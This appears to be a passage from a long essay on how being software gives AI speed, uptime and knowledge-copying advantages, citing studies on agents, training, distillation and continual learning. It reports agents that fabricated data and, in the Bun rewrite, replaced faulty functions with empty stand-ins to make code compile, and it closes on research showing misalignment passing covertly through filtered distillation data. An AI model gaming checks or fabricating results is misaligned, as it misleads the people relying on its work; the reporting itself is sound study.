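A general AI as defined here does not need a body. If it ran the factory project, it could hire builders as the manager does, but it would still have to recognise when a builder's account of the ground, the concrete or the drying time could not be true.

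## Working without sleep and at higher speed

Premise 6 is that being software multiplies a machine's other abilities, because software can work without breaks, run at higher speed and be copied. The first two would help even a single instance. Their benefit depends on how much of a job is waiting, and on whether the instance can keep going as if it had never stopped.

### Hours, speed and waiting

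A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time worker works about 2,000 of them. An AI instance that never stops works about 4.4 times as many hours. If it also works at five times human pace, it does about 22 worker-years in a year.

This assumes that there is always something to do. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. The overall gain is

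G = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

where f is the share of the original time that the faster worker can speed up, s is how many times faster it gets through that share, and 1 − f is the share that stays the same.

Suppose the furniture maker's manager needs a year for a project and spends a fifth of that time waiting for experiments, deliveries or other people. Then f, the share of the work that can be sped up, is 0.8, and s, the speedup for that share, is 22. The waiting still takes 73 days, but the other 292 days shrink to about 13. The project takes 86 days instead of 365, which is about 4.2 times as fast.

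| Share of time spent waiting | Gain from longer hours alone | Also at 5 times human pace | Also at 50 times human pace | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 22 | 219 | None |
| 5% | 3.7 | 10.7 | 18.4 | 20 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Thinking faster doesn't shorten the time a project spends waiting, such as for the results of an experiment. If a fifth of the project's time is waiting, a machine that thinks ten times faster than a person would finish about 3.6 times as fast. If only 5% is waiting, it would finish about 6.9 times as fast.

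An agent can work on other projects while it waits, and might still do 22 worker-years of work in total, but no single project would finish more than 4.2 times faster. Sotala, who applies Amdahl's law to computers with many processors, also cites John Gustafson's point that extra computing power lets people solve a bigger problem in the same time, even when it can't solve the old one faster. For example, while waiting for the permit, an agent could compare 500 factory layouts instead of the five a manager would compare.

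Sotala also argues that small differences in speed add up, since a mind that is 10% faster gains more than a month every year. If a fifth of that time is spent waiting, the gain is about four weeks, which could still decide a race between two otherwise equal companies.

### Neurons and transistors

The case for a much larger speed advantage starts from hardware. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with microprocessors, which run at about 2 billion cycles a second. He infers that anything a brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps. Brains make up for this by running a huge number of operations at once, but many important algorithms can't be split up that way.

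In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, even if it needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike. They assume that neurons fire a hundred times a second and that transistors switch billions of times a second.

They call this an illustration of what physics allows, not a prediction. It covers only passing on a spike and leaves out the calculation that determines whether a neuron fires, although they would be surprised if that needed many more than a thousand sequential steps. They also concede that a simple hard-wired version of such a brain couldn't learn.

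The speed of an AI's thinking depends on more than how fast its transistors switch, because a thought takes many operations and the chip has to fetch the data for them. A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the weights it uses from memory. Suppose a model uses 100 gigabytes of weights per token and runs on a chip that can read 8,000 gigabytes a second, about the rate of a leading Nvidia chip from 2025. Reading the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds, which limits the model to 80 tokens a second. A 2-gigahertz processor goes through 25 million cycles in that time, so the model is limited by how fast the chip reads memory rather than by how fast its transistors switch.

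Engineers can relax this limit by spreading a model over several chips or keeping its weights closer to the processor. In February 2026 OpenAI released a small coding model that generated more than 1,000 tokens a second on specialised chips. Machines can clearly get faster, but we can't infer from the factor of 10,000 how fast or expensive any particular one will be.

### How fast models work today

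According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, GPT-6 Astra generates 52 tokens a second at its highest reasoning setting and Claude Sonnet 5 generates 79. At about three quarters of a word per token, Astra produces about 2,300 words a minute, roughly ten times as fast as people read silently. Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and customers can pay for a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times that rate.

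Tokens per second are a poor guide to how quickly a model finishes a task, because models need different amounts of text to do the same work. On its general test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 for the same score. At 52 tokens a second, Astra takes just under nine minutes to generate its output for each task.

On AA-Briefcase, which tests models on multi-week office projects with thousands of source files, Claude Opus 5 took an average of 26 to 36 minutes per task at its three highest settings, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Calculating a speed ratio requires timing people on the same tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang et al., 2025) compared agents with people on office work such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents took 88% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast,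 but their work was worse and some of them fabricated data.

If half of an agent's attempts fail and a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, the factor of 8.5 falls to about 4.3. Five times human pace is therefore a reasonable assumption for tasks that agents can already do, but speed doesn't help with tasks where they fail every time.

### Tired people and shift changes

People can't close the gap by working longer. The economist John Pencavel analysed the records of British munitions workers in the First World War and found that output rose in proportion to hours only up to about 49 hours a week. Workers who put in 70 hours produced hardly more than those who put in 56.

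Lost sleep does further damage. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues reported that two weeks of sleeping six hours a night or less impaired thinking as much as one or two nights without any sleep, and that participants were largely unaware of the impairment. In 2004 Christopher Landrigan and colleagues compared two schedules for junior doctors in intensive care and found that the doctors made 36% more serious errors when they worked shifts of 24 hours or more.

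Organisations already make up for much of the time people lose to sleep by working in shifts. Hospitals and steelworks run all night, and four or five full-time employees can keep one post filled around the clock. Replacing them with a machine that never tires would save wages but wouldn't add working hours. Night shifts do have more accidents and injuries, about 30% more than morning shifts in the studies that Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker reviewed in 2003.

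People working in shifts lack continuity because they can lose information at every handover. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on nine hospitals that taught junior doctors a standard way of handing over patients. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the training, so other improvements may have contributed, but the result suggests that poor handovers cause a substantial share of errors and that a good procedure can prevent many of them.

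Shorter shifts reduce fatigue but require more handovers and more staff. In a larger trial in 2020, Landrigan and colleagues found that doctors made more serious errors after six children's intensive care units abolished the longest shifts. Those doctors also had more patients each, and the difference was no longer clear once the researchers adjusted for this. The way an organisation schedules rest can therefore cancel its benefit.

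A single AI that could work without stopping would avoid this trade-off. It would be most valuable in work like designing a factory or negotiating with a supplier, where people leave much of what matters out of their notes.

### How continuous is an agent?

Today's agents lack this kind of continuity. Claude Opus 5 has a context window of a million tokens, and at 52.8 tokens a second, its own output could fill that window in a little over five hours. Documents and tool results fill it sooner, though some software delays this by discarding old reasoning. An agent that works without a break may therefore go through something like a shift change more often than a factory worker does.

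A model's performance usually declines before its context window is full. Researchers at the company Chroma tested 18 models in 2025 and found that they grew less reliable as their input got longer, even on simple tasks. Yufeng Du and colleagues showed that this isn't only because models struggle to find the right passage. When they lengthened the input of five models that could still retrieve everything relevant, accuracy on mathematics, programming and question-answering fell by 14% to 85%, and it fell even when the added text was blank space.

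Accuracy may fall partly because a model divides its attention among all the text in its input, so adding text leaves less attention for the relevant part. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell when Du and colleagues blocked the models from attending to the irrelevant text.

Newer models handle long inputs better. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test of finding one of eight similar items in a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the company's own figures, and they measure retrieval, which Du and colleagues showed is only part of the problem.

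Unlike a tired person, an agent can recover at once by handing its work to a new instance with an empty context window. But the new instance has no information about the earlier work except what the old one passed on. Software often handles this by having a model summarise the work so far, which can go badly wrong. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in which an agent kept notes on what it had learned and rewrote them after every task. In one rewrite, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved without notes. The researchers' remedy is to add and correct small entries instead of rewriting everything.

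GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it kept only its own notes, which also suggests how much a handover can hurt performance. But agents don't need everything they forget. In 2025, Tobias Lindenbauer and colleagues found in tests on software repairs that hiding old tool output worked about as well as having a model summarise it.

Human brains use sleep partly to strengthen and reorganise memories, so sleep isn't entirely lost working time. Some researchers have agents process their memories between tasks, and liken this to sleep. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Kevin Lin and colleagues had a model study a text and write down useful inferences before anyone asked about it. The model then needed about a fifth as much computing to answer questions with the same accuracy. The benefit was greatest for questions that were easy to predict from the text.

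This processing uses computing power, but it doesn't have to interrupt the agent, because another instance can do it while the first keeps working. It improves the agent's notes but doesn't change its weights, so the agent doesn't become more skilled the way a person does after practice and a night's sleep.

### Projects that run for days

Anthropic said in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stayed focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours, but published no measurements of this. In February 2026 its researcher Nicholas Carlini described a better-documented project, in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The project took two weeks, cost about $20,000 and needed nearly 2,000 sessions, each starting with an empty context window. The compiler could build the Linux operating system, but towards the end new features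 often broke existing ones.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger project on software that people already used. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner had written it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move its 535,496 lines to Rust, a language that catches many memory errors before a program runs. The work took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

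Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For every Claude instance that wrote code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

The agents needed supervision. Two minutes into the main run, they began undoing one another's work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. On most days he read their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong.

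The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days. None of the new code worked at that point, and most of the remaining time went to fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Bun then passed its whole test suite on all six platforms. Users later found 19 new bugs, which the team has fixed.

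Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, or about 6,000 working hours. About 64 instances ran at once for 11 days, which adds up to almost 17,000 hours. By that count, an instance did only about a third as much per hour as an engineer. At 50 tokens a second, generating the project's 690 million output tokens would take about 3,800 hours. Counting only that time, an instance did about 1.6 times as much per hour as an engineer. Both figures are well below five, partly because so many instances were checking the work of others. The project was fast mainly because many instances worked at once.

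Working without breaks also helped the agents. Eleven days contain 264 hours, of which a full-time employee works about 60. Between one and four in the morning on 6 May, the agents recorded 798 sets of changes. Four days later, when they were working through failing tests, they recorded only 55 in 24 hours. Slow test runs may be one reason for the drop, since faster thinking doesn't shorten them.

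The task suited agents unusually well, because the old program defined the right behaviour and more than a million automatic checks could confirm it. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and the estimate of three engineers is his own. But others can check that the new version is in use, and Willison (2026) found it in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

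### When the rest of the work cannot keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check. The monthly average took ten months to rise from 21.2 to 44.3.

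Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%, while AI reviewers made up the difference. Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, after adjusting for size.

The company had unlimited AI budgets and managers who wanted the change, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. Other things also changed during those months. In their most cautious main estimate, AI raised each developer's output about 1.5 times.

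In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. They found that the gains from AI tools shrink at every stage on the way to a finished product.

| What they measured | Output after adopting all types of AI tool, compared with before |
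|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Four app marketplaces received more new apps, but total use of new apps didn't increase. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

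They summarise the pattern as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero neither can replace the other at all. In a simple one-stage version of such a model, the gain is

G = ((1 − f) + f · s^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where f is now the weight of the part that AI speeds up, s is how much more of it AI produces, and σ is the elasticity. With σ = 0.5 this is exactly Amdahl's law. With σ = 0.25 the bottleneck is tighter. If both parts have equal weight, even unlimited AI output raises the total by only 26%, whereas Amdahl's law would allow it to double.

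A likely reason is that faster work adds to the work of whoever handles the next step. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers had twice as many pull requests to check, and those written with AI were larger. Review, the slow part of the job, therefore grew, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part stays the same size.

The human review bottleneck is partly a choice, because a company can let AI do the checking as well. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a heated dispute between those who see human review as the obstacle to the promised gains and those who want people to remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code. A study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to reverse, which is evidence against a sudden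 drop in quality. But that measure would miss faults that take years to appear and code that nobody on the staff understands any more.

A company can make this choice only for work it controls. The furniture maker could let agents check each other's drawings overnight, but the law requires the permit office's approval, so that wait won't get shorter until the office works faster.

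## Copying learned knowledge between instances

When the furniture maker's factory manager retires, the successor gets a few weeks of conversation and a shelf of files. If the manager were an AI system, the company could start a second instance with everything the model learned in training (part of premise 6). The second instance might not know what the first one learned on the job.

### Hinton's argument

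Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks digital computers are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a 2023 lecture, he points out that digital software is separate from the machine it runs on, so the same weights work on any suitable computer and survive when one breaks. A brain's connection strengths are useful only with that brain's own neurons, so a person's knowledge is lost at death unless someone else has learned to produce similar answers. Hinton calls this kind of learning, education, "a slow and painful process".

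Thousands of identical digital agents can each study a different dataset and then average the changes to their weights, so that each gains from what all the others learned. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page summarises a June 2025 talk in which Hinton said this makes them "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information. Stellar Moments, an unofficial summary of another talk, reports that he said "billions". It also includes his analogy of a thousand students who each take one course and end up knowing the content of all thousand.

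Hinton argues that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person because copies of a model can share what they learn. This accurately describes how companies train models, but it is less accurate about models in use.

### Duplicating the weights

The simplest way to share knowledge between instances is to copy the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each is 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send in 27 minutes. The copy has every skill of the original, including those nobody could describe.

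Running the copy costs more than making it. The weights alone fill 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, although many instances can share those weights at once. Copying the weights doesn't copy the text in an instance's context window, but the operator can copy that too, and the new instance will continue from the same point.

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that a company can spread the cost of training an AI over thousands of copies, so it can afford to give them expertise that would be too expensive to teach a single employee. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gives only a 25% chance that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

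### Averaging what the copies learn

Training adjusts weights with the help of a gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how much the model's error would change if that weight went up slightly. Suppose K copies start with the same weights θ, and each calculates a gradient g from its own share of the data. They all then make the same update:

θ_new = θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

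where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The copies stay identical because they started out the same and made the same change. If their shares of data are equally large, the result is the same, apart from rounding, as if one machine had processed everything. So averaging gradients loses nothing, and it is the usual way to train large models. The cost is communication, because the copies have to exchange a list as long as the model itself after every step.

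Adding copies makes each update more accurate, with diminishing returns. A gradient from a few examples is noisy, since those examples may be unusual. Averaging over B examples (the batch size) divides the variance of the noise by B. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived how much one step can then reduce the error:

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

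Here ΔL_max is the improvement from a perfectly accurate gradient, and B_noise is roughly the batch size at which the noise is as large as the gradient.

| Batch size, compared with B_noise | Progress per step, as a share of the maximum | Progress per example, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% | 91% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 91% | 9% |
| 100 times | 99% | 1% |

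A gradient gives the slope only at the model's current weights. Once the copies have measured that slope accurately, more data only confirms it, and they have to take a step before they can measure the slope at the next point. A thousand copies therefore can't replace a thousand sequential steps. By the same theory, completing a training run in only 10% more than the minimum number of steps requires 11 times the minimum amount of data.

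The useful number of copies depends on the task. McCandlish and colleagues found limits ranging from tens of thousands of examples for recognising images to millions for playing the video game Dota 2. They expected noisier gradients in complex reinforcement learning, where luck affects the outcome and it is hard to tell which action led to the reward. If that holds for paid work, agents that learn by running shops or factories could usefully pool their experience in larger numbers than agents that learn from text.

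Later measurements have confirmed the general pattern but not the numbers the formula predicts. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training partly trained language models with various batch sizes to find the largest batch size that did not harm training. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, this limit started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens per step. Estimates based on gradient noise were too low by several orders of magnitude. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the limit rose, the researchers trained the smaller model in 43% fewer steps, with a slightly better result.

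Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that the limit grows with the amount of training data and hardly at all with the size of the model. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, estimates that the best batch size grows as the amount of data to the power of 0.566. By that estimate, ten times as much data calls for batches 3.7 times as large and 2.7 times as many steps. More copies can therefore learn in parallel when there is more data, but the number of steps that must happen in sequence also grows. The exact numbers are disputed. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the 2018 relationship between steps and data fails under the learning-rate schedules that developers now use.

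Copies of a model can share what they learn without communicating after every training step. In a method called DiLoCo, each copy trains alone for a while and then sends the change in its weights. The system averages these changes, applies the average to the last shared version, and sends the result back to every copy. This is very close to what Hinton describes. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) let the copies train alone for 30 steps at a time and cut communication by a factor of more than 100.

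The loss of quality was small and shrank as models grew. With eight copies, the prediction error was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model did slightly better than in ordinary training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that such methods also work when each copy sees a different kind of data. This matters for Hinton's argument because copies doing different jobs would have very different experiences.

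### Merging models that trained apart

Developers can also combine models long after their training has diverged. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues took several versions of one image model, each trained further on a different task, and subtracted the original weights from each. They then added the differences, τ, back to the original:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ · (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_n)

where λ controls how strongly the changes apply. The merger takes a few minutes of arithmetic and no training data. With two tasks, the merged model kept about 99% of the specialised models' accuracy on average, and with eight it kept about 91%.

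The loss comes from interference. One skill may need a higher value for a weight while another needs a lower one, and adding the two changes together gives a value that suits neither. In 2023 Prateek Yadav and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding small changes and, for each weight, keeping only changes in the dominant direction. This helps when the conflicting changes are unimportant, but something is still lost when both skills depend on the same weight.

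Merging also requires a common ancestor. Two networks that started from different random weights may do the same calculation with their units in a different order. If unit 1 detects prices and unit 2 detects dates in one network, and the order is reversed in the other, averaging their weights produces two units that each respond to a mixture of prices and dates. A company therefore can't take the accounting skill out of one developer's model and add it to another's by arithmetic. Bostrom anticipated this difficulty. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he imagines a billion copies of a program synchronising every hour, but warns that direct memory transfer needs standardised formats and would not work between just any two machine minds.

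### Teaching one model with another

Distillation works across different formats. A "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger one. If the teacher gives the possible next tokens probabilities p and the student gives them probabilities q, training reduces

Σ p · log(p / q)

which is zero only when the two agree. The probabilities contain more than the right answer. A teacher that expects the next word to be "oak" with 60% probability, "beech" with 35% and "glass" with almost none is also providing information about which materials resemble each other.

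Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean showed in 2015 how much one neural network can learn from another's outputs. They trained a student network on a teacher network's outputs for handwritten digits, leaving out every example of a 3. After they corrected the student's bias against that digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

Often the student trains only on the teacher's text, without the probabilities. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions by its R1 model. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%. The same small model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

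Training a student model on a teacher model's examples resembles the slow and painful education Hinton describes, but the teacher doesn't tire and the student can study 800,000 solutions. It takes more computation than copying a file, because the teacher has to write the examples and the student has to train on them. It also transfers only the knowledge that the examples reveal, so a student trained on answers to mathematics questions has little chance to learn what its teacher knows about timber.

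### Small modules and written notes

Developers can store a new skill separately instead of changing the whole model. The best-known method, LoRA, was published by Edward Hu and colleagues in 2021. It leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables:

W_new = W + B · A

If W has 12,288 rows and columns, it contains 151 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain about 197,000 numbers, 768 times fewer. For GPT-3, a model whose weights took up 350 gigabytes, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each new task to about 35 megabytes.

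A server can keep one large model in memory and attach a different module for each customer, which keeps the skills from interfering with each other. But a module works only with the model it was trained with, so the customer has to train a new one when the developer replaces that model. In 2024 Dan Biderman and colleagues found that models trained with LoRA modules usually learned less programming and mathematics than models trained in full, but also forgot less of what they had known before.

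Agents can also share knowledge by writing it down. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved each skill it mastered as a short program. It could reuse the programs in a new world, and they also helped a different agent. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a similar idea for office work called Skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent opens when it needs them for a task.

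Notes take up only kilobytes, people can read and correct them, and they work with any capable model. However, an instance has to reread them each time, which uses up room in its context window. Notes also transfer knowledge through language, which Hinton considers the human handicap, although a machine reads much faster than a person. They leave out anything the first instance could do but not describe.

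The quality of the notes matters a lot. In early 2026 SkillsBench, a test of this approach, found that instructions prepared by people raised agents' success rates by about 16 percentage points on average. Instructions that the models wrote for themselves before starting didn't help on average. The test didn't let agents build up notes over months of work, so it may understate how much experience would help.

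### How much knowledge moves?

Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, according to a 2019 comparison of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. The blogger alexiglad cites a range of 39 to 60 in *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*. At 39 bits a second, an hour of speech carries about 18 kilobytes. The weights of a trillion-weight model take up 2 terabytes, equal to 114 million hours of speech, or 13,000 years of one person talking without a break.

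The calculation is right, but it compares the size of a file with the content of a conversation, and a file can be much larger than the knowledge in it. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that language models store at most about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, so the 2-terabyte file would hold at most about 250 gigabytes of such knowledge. Copies that learn together can also exchange their updates at very low precision. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a system that uses 4 bits per number instead of 16.

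The ratio is most misleading when two copies already share nearly everything. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their changes. Suppose one instance trains on a megabyte of notes about the permit office. Its new weights take up 2 terabytes, but another copy could reach the same weights by training on the same notes in the same way. All the new information therefore fits into one megabyte, as much as in about 57 hours of speech.

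Counting bits also understates how much speech can convey. "Use the northern supplier" is a very short message, but a listener who knows the business can work out a new delivery schedule from it. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores only about a billion bits. A person could pass all of that on by speaking for roughly 7,100 hours, or three and a half working years, if it could all be put into words and the listener forgot nothing.

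Time is a better measure of the advantage than bits. A company that needs a second experienced manager may have to wait years for someone to gain the experience, while a second copy of a trained model is ready within an hour. Copying can save those years even if most of the file is redundant, but it transfers only what is already in the weights.

### Learning on the job

In June 2025 Patel argued that models' failure to learn on the job was the main obstacle to replacing office workers with AI. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, for tasks such as choosing clips and tidying transcripts. He found the models about average at these tasks, but they did not improve with feedback as an employee would. He wrote that people are valuable mostly because they build up context, examine their own failures, and pick up small improvements as they practise.

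Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student. No student would learn to play from the instructions, however good they were. He thought it as likely as not that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do.

He concluded from the same argument that if a model could learn this way, its copies could do every job in the economy and pool what they learned, and it might become superintelligent without any further advance in algorithms. His objection to rapid progress therefore also supports premise 6, provided that someone solves continual learning.

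OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do Copies of an AI Really Learn and Share Instantly?") accuses Hinton of hiding this condition. He tells general audiences that when one copy learns something, the others know it at once. But today's language models do not learn in real time, and what looks like memory is stored text that the software adds to the conversation. This criticism is fair for current products.

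OhmyNews makes two weaker objections. The first is that rounding and timing differences prevent copies on different machines from ever calculating in exactly the same way. But DiLoCo's copies drift much further apart than that between updates, and averaging still works. The second is that one copy's experience may push a weight up while another's pushes it down. Gradients conflict all the time in ordinary training, which is why developers average them. But conflict does harm when both copies are right about their own surroundings. If one town's permit office requires paper forms and another's requires email, the model has to learn which office requires which, and a simple average of the two habits won't teach it that.

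Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that broad training and very long context windows might be enough without AI learning on the job. That could be true of work where the relevant experience fits into text, but it's less plausible for the work of a manager whose judgement comes from ten years of projects.

### Why new training overwrites old skills

Continuing to train the model on whatever happens at work risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other digits, then to add two, and found that it rapidly lost the first skill.

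A model with two weights shows how new training can damage earlier knowledge. Suppose it predicts that a simple building permit takes *a* weeks and a factory permit takes *a* + *b* weeks. It has already learned that simple permits take two weeks, so *a* = 2, while *b* is still 0. It then trains only on factory permits, which take five weeks. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so training raises them equally, to *a* = 3.5 and *b* = 1.5. The model now predicts factory permits correctly, but it also predicts 3.5 weeks for a simple permit. Setting *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 would have been correct for both, but the factory data fit either solution equally well.

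Mixing old examples into the new training solves the problem here, and developers often do this. It becomes expensive when a model has learned from trillions of tokens and has to update every day. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead added a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks:

total error = new error + (λ / 2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ is its estimated importance to the old tasks, and λ sets how cautious the training is. In the permit example, a has a high F and b has none, so training mostly changes b. The penalty becomes a burden as tasks accumulate, because fewer and fewer weights remain free to change.

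Another way to limit forgetting is to change very few weights. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a model with a large bank of separate memory slots. Its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 89% after ordinary training and by 71% with LoRA. When they updated only the slots that the model used unusually heavily for the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well. The training method also matters, since Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserved unrelated skills much better than imitation did.

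These results suggest that forgetting is an engineering problem that researchers can reduce, but they don't yet show a model learning from one job for a year. Much of what a manager learns is judgement, which is harder to test than facts. The model would also have to decide for itself which events are worth learning from.

### What products do in late 2026

General-purpose products in late 2026 still mostly rely on fixed weights and stored text. Chatbots save notes about a user or search earlier conversations, and coding agents read instruction files that people or other agents have written for a project. To update the weights, developers collect new data, train a new version centrally, and release it. Every instance then gets the new knowledge at once, as Hinton says, but only after weeks or months, and only if the developer chose to include it.

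Some narrower products come closer to his picture. Google's keyboard for Android phones has used federated learning since 2017. Each phone trains a small model on what its owner types and sends only the change in weights to a server, which averages the changes from many phones into a better model for all of them.

In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it updates the model that suggests a programmer's next piece of code. Several times a day, it releases a version, records which suggestions users accept, trains the model on the results and releases an improved version. One such model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In March 2026 the company said it was doing the same with its coding agent, as often as every five hours.

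The model does learn from its work this way, and every copy gets what it learns. But this requires quick feedback from a huge number of users, and the model learns what suits programmers in general, whereas Patel wanted a model that learns what one employer wants from a few corrections. Some jobs also provide far less feedback, such as managing a factory, where a manager gets perhaps a dozen permit decisions in a decade.

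### Secrets

Companies may not want their AI's experience to spread. If a furniture maker's agent discovers a cheaper way to dry oak, the owner will not want a rival's agent to know it the next day. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on data from business customers, which keeps copies in much of the economy from pooling what they learn.

Sending weight changes instead of documents can still expose what the documents contain. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images and text from gradients alone. Trained models can also repeat their training data, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2020 when they got GPT-2 to reproduce people's names and phone numbers.

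Engineers can protect individuals by limiting each contribution and adding random noise to the average. This works because no single contributor can change the result much. But it also makes it hard for the shared model to learn something that only one copy has discovered, which is the kind of knowledge Hinton's argument is about. A large company could avoid this conflict by pooling experience only among its own agents, which would give it an advantage over smaller rivals.

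### Copying faults along with skills

A copy of a model's weights contains every fault of the original. Experiments that Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues published in July 2025 suggest that distillation may also pass on faults, even when the teacher model's examples are checked and the bad ones removed.

Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list in the right format, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning.

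A more serious fault also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained a teacher model on insecure computer code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number lists it produced. A student trained on those lists still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

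The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers can't have contained a hidden message that any reader could pick up. Cloud and colleagues explain it mathematically. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. For any given input, its outputs change by about J·d, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. Training the student to match those outputs moves its weights in the direction JᵀJ·d. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

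d · (JᵀJ·d) = |J·d|²

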